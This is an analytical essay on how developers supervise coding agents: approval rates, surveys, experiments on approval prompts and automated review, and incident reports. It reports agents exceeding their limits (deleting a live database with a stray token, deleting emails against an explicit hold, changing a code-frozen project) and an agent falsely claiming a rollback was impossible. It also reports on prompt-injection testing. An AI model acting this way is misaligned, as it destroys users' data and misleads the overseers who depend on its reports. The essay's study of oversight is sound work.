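The most experienced users in this comparison are unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably quit long before reaching that many sessions. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore reflect who kept using the tool, not only growing trust.

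The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Because the rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause and that people were also trusting the tool with more ambitious work.

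Two outside datasets show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on customer data from a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, gives a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes for spring 2026.

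A long run doesn't always involve much autonomy. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

### Better-aimed supervision, or less of it?

Anthropic interprets its figures to mean that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience, with new users approving each action and so having little reason to interrupt, and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

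Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, also fits this view. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from someone who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. Good supervisors may give better instructions and so need to check less.

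But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. A rough calculation shows how much checking the interruptions replace. A typical session in the second study had about four turns with about ten actions each, so 100 sessions would have 400 turns and 4,000 actions. If full auto-approval rises from 20 of those sessions to 40, another 800 actions run with no chance of a prompt. Interruptions rise from 20 to 36 over the same 400 turns.

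The 16 extra interruptions replace up to 800 chances to reject an action. This may still be worthwhile, because many of the 800 actions would be harmless reads that never needed approval, people approve nearly all the prompts they do see, and one timely interruption can prevent an hour of wasted work. But the interruptions have to come at the right moments, and the logs don't show whether anyone was watching the other turns, since a programmer who reads every line without objecting leaves the same record as one who has left the desk.

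A more direct test would compare how often people interrupt auto-approved sessions with how often they interrupt other sessions. Anthropic doesn't make that comparison in its article, and it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

People also supervised agents less closely on more complex work. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Complex work usually gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong, though it isn't necessarily dangerous.

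Jellyfish Research reports an even larger gap. People were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Much of this gap is due to turn length, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in response to nearly half of its turns. Users did this about as often when the agent wrote almost all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

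Even with users' objections, sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. An automated scanner counted the flaws, and differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Still, users can object only to what they notice, and code with a security flaw often appears to work.

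Both interpretations are probably partly right. Experienced users seem good at noticing when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, and they inspect fewer of its individual actions. This works for a slow mistake, such as rebuilding the wrong part of the shop, but not for a command that deletes the order database, which could finish before the programmer can stop it.

### How often the agent stops to ask

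Users could safely watch less if the agent reliably asked for help when it needed it. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

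In the public logs, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that agents' independence may be growing faster than their ability to tell when they need help. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because their volunteers were early adopters, who may write clearer requests or choose different work.

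Neither study shows whether the questions came at the right time. During the date job, the agent might ask whether the programmer prefers "5 December" or "5th December" and never ask about the courier.

### What people have switched off

Saved settings are stronger evidence than interruptions, because they show what an agent may do whether or not anyone is watching. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

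Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The 62% includes people who did so only once, perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% is more worrying, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran on isolated machines, where it recommends that mode. The company published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default.

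UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that people had left in public projects on GitHub.

| What the agent could do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with a tool that can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from or upload to any web address with a common command | 21.3% |
| Push changes to a shared copy of the project | 19.7% |
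| Run any Python program | 14.5% |

Nearly a fifth of these files would have let an agent delete a colleague's branch without asking for permission, because they allowed pushes and deleting a remote branch is a kind of push. Only 1.1% contained any rule that blocked an action.

People may add these rules without much thought. UpGuard notes that when someone keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which may cover a command with any arguments. A programmer who approves three harmless downloads could then end up allowing every download. Most people keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than average. Auto mode now ignores the broadest rules, so they carry less risk for people who use it.

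### A survey of 203 developers

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they granted in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Their answers can show how one person treats different kinds of work, which logs and settings don't.

About 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy (a rating of 4 or 5) for testing, compared with 39% for security work and 34% for planning. But the answers for each activity covered the whole scale. For testing, 12% supervised agents closely and 13% let them plan independently.

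The researchers estimated that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the agent's autonomy, while differences between activities, such as writing tests or planning, explained only 2.1%.

This leaves 70.3% of the variance unexplained. Some of it is probably measurement error, but some may come from people matching autonomy to the task in their own ways. One developer might trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite. The categories are also so broad that "testing" could mean checking a date format or the software in a medical device. The result is good evidence against a strong shared rule, such as "supervise security work closely", but it doesn't show that individuals ignore the task when granting autonomy.

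The survey's findings on approvals are harder to reconcile with careful matching. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

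"At least one of seven" is an easy standard to meet, and no single type went above 36% across the whole sample. Approving a familiar web connection without close checking may be sensible, but the lowest figure, 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, is harder to justify. People who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the types, including destructive commands. Code review may still give people a false sense of security, because an agent can read a password or delete a database without changing the code they review.

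Developers who granted more autonomy didn't compensate with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. In 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards, the researchers found no significant link.

Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

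Of these developers, 57% said they still watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Like the interruptions in Anthropic's logs, these answers suggest that people watch much more for bad work than for dangerous actions.

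The survey has substantial limits. The answers are self-reports, and the researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a paid survey site, without seeking a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions, and some of the 251 they removed for being finished suspiciously fast may have been genuine. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which is reassuring. The survey also ran in August and September, while Claude Code, which 79% of respondents used, was changing its default, so some respondents may have seen few prompts in the month they were describing.

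### How people decide on a single request

In an October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, 107 survey respondents answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many probably do all three on different days, which would help explain why care varies so much.

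They did distinguish between actions. About 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% did the same when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than change them, and 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. Most also allowed more when the agent worked in an isolated environment. These rules are reasonable and fit the differences in scope and reach that make some jobs more dangerous.

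But people didn't always stick to them. A third had become less careful over time, and one interviewee who was repeatedly asked for similar permissions eventually "stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, simply told the agent to generate it, tested the result and shipped it. Another interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

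About 70% of respondents watched more closely when work was important or risky, but 32% relaxed once an agent had performed well several times. Those successes would probably have exposed common mistakes, but they are weaker grounds for relaxing about rare ones, as Karpathy learned from his perfect drive in 2013. The study also relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so it may undercount the prompts they didn't read, which people seldom remember.

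### Do people match the level to the task?

How much autonomy developers say they would accept depends a good deal on the task. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI involved. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight, but they accepted less autonomy for design and for work with other people. They were also less willing to let AI act for them when they felt accountable for the result.

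Developers were more willing to let AI make decisions on mentally demanding tasks. This could make supervision harder, because those may also be the tasks where they would struggle most to spot a bad decision.

Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience matter more in practice than in principle. They also point out that many tools set permissions for a whole session or project. The programmer might turn off approval prompts for the date job, which she can easily undo, and an hour later ask the same agent to tidy up the order database. The setting would be sensible for the first task, but it would carry over to the second without her deciding that it should.

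The two surveys used different questions and different samples, so the contrast between what people would accept and what they do is only suggestive. Combined with the logs and settings, though, it suggests that users don't reliably match autonomy to each task. People seem to have a general level of comfort with autonomy, become more cautious about certain actions, and lose some of that caution when they are busy or the agent has been doing well.

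Vendors therefore can't assume that a user who chose a level has weighed the risk of her current task. Rules about particular actions, such as always asking before deleting data, probably fit people's judgment better than one level for a whole session. But the files UpGuard collected suggest that few people write restrictive rules themselves, so most users will have to rely on the vendor's defaults or an administrator for that protection.

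## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Until August 2026, Claude Code protected its users mainly by asking them to approve risky actions. Such prompts help only if people can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. People mostly fail to do this in coding sessions, though they did much better in an experiment with everyday errands.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

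Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in August. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve actions without checking them carefully. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, such as running a project's tests, so even a careful reviewer would approve most requests. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, which is more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would also have a 97% approval rate, but would catch only 3% of the dangerous actions.

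A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single action does. The programmer might reject a plan for the date job because it overlooks the courier, or because she has since had a better idea, but she is unlikely to have an opinion about listing the files in a folder. To measure attention, researchers have to show people a dangerous request and count how many refuse it.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

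Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command when asked to approve it. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only the tester or only the automated review caught the command, so we can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

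| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model let through, or about 5%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, people would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people too, so adding a tester's judgment to the model's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

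Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because attention runs out. In its example, a reviewer who has answered 300 prompts approves a malicious action, while one who has answered only five reads each request carefully. The experiment supports the claim about the tired reviewer better than the claim about the fresh one. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts would probably help but wouldn't make most people read carefully.

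There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that automated review would become the default. The testers also worked in an artificial project, where deleting a database would not have harmed them. The programmer would probably look harder at a command that affected her own shop. But even if the testers caught three times as many dangerous commands when the stakes were real, they would still miss more than half.

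The result also fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which most developers who reviewed code carefully still often approved some actions without looking closely. The programmer and blogger Willison accepted that constant confirmations don't keep people safe, but pointed out that automated review had let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the harm the agent had done and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

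Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial project, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval when working on a live database, where an agent can do the most damage. Manual sessions may therefore have been more dangerous to begin with.

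Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt because the users' own standing rules allowed them. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage. The comparison is reasonable evidence of how the two modes performed as people used them, but weak evidence of whether users read the prompts.

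### How often is automated review wrong?

A reviewer can err by allowing a dangerous action or by stopping a harmless one. In March, Anthropic tested automated review on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the review blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate set of 52 real cases of overreach, where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the review missed 17%, or about nine.

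With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Someone had also noticed the overreach in all 52, either by refusing the action at the time or by flagging it later. Overreach that nobody noticed could be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic could have caught more of these cases by being stricter. A quick first check missed 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, about 20 times as many as the full review did.

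Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully, but its later experiment suggests that few people are that careful. The reviewing model has changed since March, so current error rates may be different.

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scale or risk was not. A request to remove old files, for instance, might not specify which files counted as old. Auto mode let 81% of the unsafe actions through.

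Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed anything. But even among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to having tested a different kind of work. Their result also suggests that people have one advantage over the model, because a programmer knows which files she meant, even though she may be bad at reading commands.

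Sometimes a command doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file of instructions in the project, so the same command can remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project and the source code in another.

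Researchers tested auto mode with an OpenAI model reviewing the agent's commands instead of Anthropic's model. Of 682 tasks designed to lead an agent into harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when every command ran without approval. In a second set of tasks, they hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, and auto mode reduced harmful outcomes only from 72% to 63%. Each of these tasks had a harmless version with the same request and the same command, so a reviewer who saw only those two things could do no better than guess which version was dangerous.

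People can't always tell from an approval prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval prompts had contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the script. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the practitioner expected.

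Automated review must also handle the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models run in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Automated review made more difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19% to 6%.

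Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he would believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. He described a project whose instructions tell the agent to use a malicious package to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, and he didn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it.

### Supervising an assistant's errands

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant for one day as it sorted their email and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished their travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach.

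Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, which had 44 people, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

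The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it. The last column includes only people whose own rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
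| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of the overreach and completed 94% of the necessary actions. They may have approved some of the overreach deliberately, because a traveller might welcome a call to the airport even if she hadn't asked for one. Excluding that call, they let through 32% of the overreach.

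In the automated review group, the model flagged every case of overreach, and people still approved almost half of them. Claude Code's auto mode blocks risky actions itself, but a system that only flags them for the user relies on the user to reject them.

Standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary actions, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, though, because they couldn't have known what would come up that day.

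The reason people approved more actions after choosing "ask" for themselves is less clear. The most cautious people might have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the last column, but that can't explain the whole difference. With automatic outcomes included, standing rules still let through 60% of all overreach, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action. The difference between standing rules and automated review was smaller and could be due to chance after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

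People didn't always follow the preferences they had stated before the simulated day began, either. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a question about a similar action later saw a prompt for the overreach action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may not have been paying much attention. People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so this feeling is a poor guide to how well an arrangement protects them.

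### Why did people do better with errands?

People who had to approve every action in Yan's experiment caught about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. Non-programmers are unlikely to be better reviewers in general, so the gap probably comes from differences between the two experiments.

Overreach was much more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study went beyond the request, so participants saw one every two or three approval prompts and had a reason to keep reading them. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command in a whole session.

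The prompts were also easier to understand. Someone who reads "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" knows what will happen and to what, but to understand a shell command they may need to know several abbreviations and what is in the folder. If the agent in the date job needed approval to change the shop's database, the programmer would probably react more strongly to "Rewrite the dates on all past orders" than to the name of a migration script.

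Yan's participants had only one task, which was to supervise the assistant. They answered at most 18 prompts, and those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, so each prompt interrupted them.

Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately. Yan's participants also had no real money or private messages at risk, and the experiment covered one short scripted day. Their attention might also fall during longer use with fewer cases of overreach.

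Plain-language descriptions also have to be accurate. Yan's researchers had checked theirs in advance, but a real product would need software to produce them. Yan's prototype used a model to sort tools into categories such as deleting or spending, based on what their developers had written about them. When it applied a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. A clear description of the wrong action could be more dangerous than a confusing command, because the user would have less reason to check it.

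### Habituation to security warnings

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Computer security researchers studied it long before coding agents existed.

Microsoft's Windows Vista asked for permission before a program changed important parts of the system. According to Fathi's *User Account Control*, home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts in 2008, and 91% after a major update. As with Claude Code, those rates alone didn't show that people were careless. But in a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one.

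Microsoft then tested simpler prompts that showed where a file came from and asked a more meaningful question. Of the people who saw these, 83% could explain why the prompt had appeared. That supports the idea that plain language helped Yan's participants, although people can understand a prompt and still approve a dangerous action.

Vista's prompts also led developers to rewrite programs that had been requesting more access than they needed, a benefit that didn't depend on anyone reading the prompts. The number of applications and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

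Habituation can begin very quickly. For *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 young adults while they looked at security warnings and ordinary software screenshots, six times each. With repetition, activity fell steadily in areas involved in vision and rose in areas linked to mind-wandering. Some areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but the response to both faded at a similar rate.

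The participants only said whether each image was common in their experience, so the scans don't show what they would have approved. But Kirwan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which attention to warnings dropped after two or three exposures. If people respond to approval prompts the same way, many of Anthropic's testers could have stopped reading closely within minutes, which would help explain why they missed so much even early in a session.

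In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) report an online experiment in which people who had grown used to frequent notifications unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning they were seeing for the first time. They had carried over their habit from one kind of message to the other, and the effect depended on how similar the two looked. Because the cause was habit rather than fatigue, the term "approval fatigue" can mislead by suggesting that people mainly need a rest.

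Coding agents create nearly ideal conditions for approving requests out of habit. A request to delete a shop's database can appear in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to run tests. Even a rested programmer may approve the deletion automatically.

### An illustration with 10,000 actions

In a made-up example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless. The table applies error rates from the experiments to each arrangement.

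| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions stopped | Prompts a person answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A person approves each action, as Anthropic's testers did | 8.6 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| The same person, at the rate after 50 prompts | 9.5 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| A person approves each action, as Yan's participants did | 4.0 | About 590 | 10,000 |
| Automated review blocks risky actions | 1.7 | 40 | Almost none |
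| Automated review refers risky actions to a person | 5.5 | About 5 | 48 |

The 300 harmless actions come from Claude Code users' 3% refusal rate, and the 590 come from the 6% of necessary actions that Yan's participants refused. The rows for automated review use Anthropic's March figures, and the last row adds the decisions of Yan's automated review group. Results in real systems would differ because the rates come from different people doing different tasks.

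A person who behaves like Anthropic's testers refuses more than 200 harmless actions for every dangerous one. Many of those refusals may still be useful, because people also refuse actions when the agent is doing the job badly.

When automated review can block actions, about a fifth as many dangerous ones run as when a person like the testers reviews them. The user would lose this advantage if she then gave the agent five times as much risky work. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted auto mode produced only about 25% more pull requests, though a pull request can involve any number of risky actions.

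Automated review's advantage over the testers also depends on the kind of danger the agent encounters. If all 10 dangerous actions came from ambiguous requests like those of Ji and colleagues, about eight would get past automated review, almost as many as would get past the testers.

Asking a person to approve risky actions lets most of the harmless ones run, but also more than half of the dangerous ones. The person is more likely to pay attention now that about one prompt in six is dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. Yan's participants saw an even higher share of dangerous prompts, but still approved nearly half of the overreach that the model had flagged.

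## What mistakes do users make as autonomy rises, and who answers for them?

When a programmer accepts code one line at a time, a mistake usually affects only that line. When she hands a whole job to an agent, her mistakes are in the request, the settings and the passwords she leaves where the agent can use them. She may not discover them until the agent has finished.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, first posted in April 2026, covers 290 public reports of file damage and leaks from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, somebody had suffered confirmed harm. The others described either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

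### How agents came to damage people's files

Many reports had more than one cause. Gaps in the tool's protections contributed to 218 reports, the model's errors to 168, and the user's review to 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

The 80 reports from sessions without approval prompts are about 28% of the total, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks off in June 2026. If users of other tools behaved similarly, sessions without prompts produced roughly their share of the reports, so the 80 are weak evidence that approval prompts would have prevented harm. The comparison is crude because a report may not mention the setting, and people who switch off prompts may do different work. Still, it fits the evidence that people catch few dangerous commands when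 an agent asks for approval.

Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered from the damage, 40% involved permanent file loss and only 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it continued without acknowledging the damage.

In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but applied it too widely. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. That request would have been clear to a colleague. A vaguer one, such as the request to remove "old files" in Ji and colleagues' test, leaves the agent even more to guess. Naming the folder would help, and the user could then check the result against it.

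Another mistake is leaving a permission in place after the job it was granted for. A Cursor user switched off deletion protection so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Approval prompts can encourage this mistake. The researchers show one that Codex displayed when asked to change one word in one file. It contains a dense line of code and includes an option to skip future approvals for "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the agent has access to.

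Users can also miss a single character that changes what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named with just a tilde (~). The program that runs such commands reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead. Someone who knew the agent's goal could easily have approved the command, because it appeared to match that goal.

### An instruction the agent lost

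In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. The agent had handled a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026). She then connected her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini in her home. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Fortune (2026) reported that her post about the incident made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

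According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during *compaction*, when the software condenses earlier conversation. A full inbox contains more text than a test one, so moving to real email probably made compaction more likely just as mistakes became more serious.

Yue had made a request in conversation and expected it to work as a limit. She studies the reliability of AI systems professionally, so if she could make this mistake, most users could. The file-damage study includes 56 reports of agents that didn't follow their instructions. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 reports and lost it from the conversation in 28. Some reports involved both. A longer memory would therefore solve only part of the problem.

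### A frozen project and a false answer

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had put the project under a code freeze, during which nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr says the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

Some database queries then came back empty, and the agent responded with destructive commands. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that Replit used the same database for testing and the live app. The commands erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

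The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Both statements were false, and they nearly kept him from recovering the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

People trust plausible answers in routine work as well as in emergencies. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how a woman with no formal training in software engineering built a healthcare platform with coding agents. She couldn't judge the code, so she relied on automated checks and reviewing agents. Several monitors confirmed that steps of a backup had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.

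Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and 78 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78% of all 100 checks had passed. The operator learned to verify her tests by recreating a fault and seeing whether they failed.

### Nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in *staging*, an environment for trying out changes away from the live system, when it found login details that didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's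 hosting company.

The agent needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab later gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company had recovered all the data, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane, like Lemkin, had wrongly believed the data was lost.

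When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The reply is good evidence that the agent had those rules in its instructions, but weaker evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model explaining its actions afterwards produces new text to fit the conversation, and the explanation may be wrong.

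### Would a lower level have prevented the harm?

| Incident | Setting in force | Would a lower level have helped? | What would have protected the data at any level |
|---|---|---|---|
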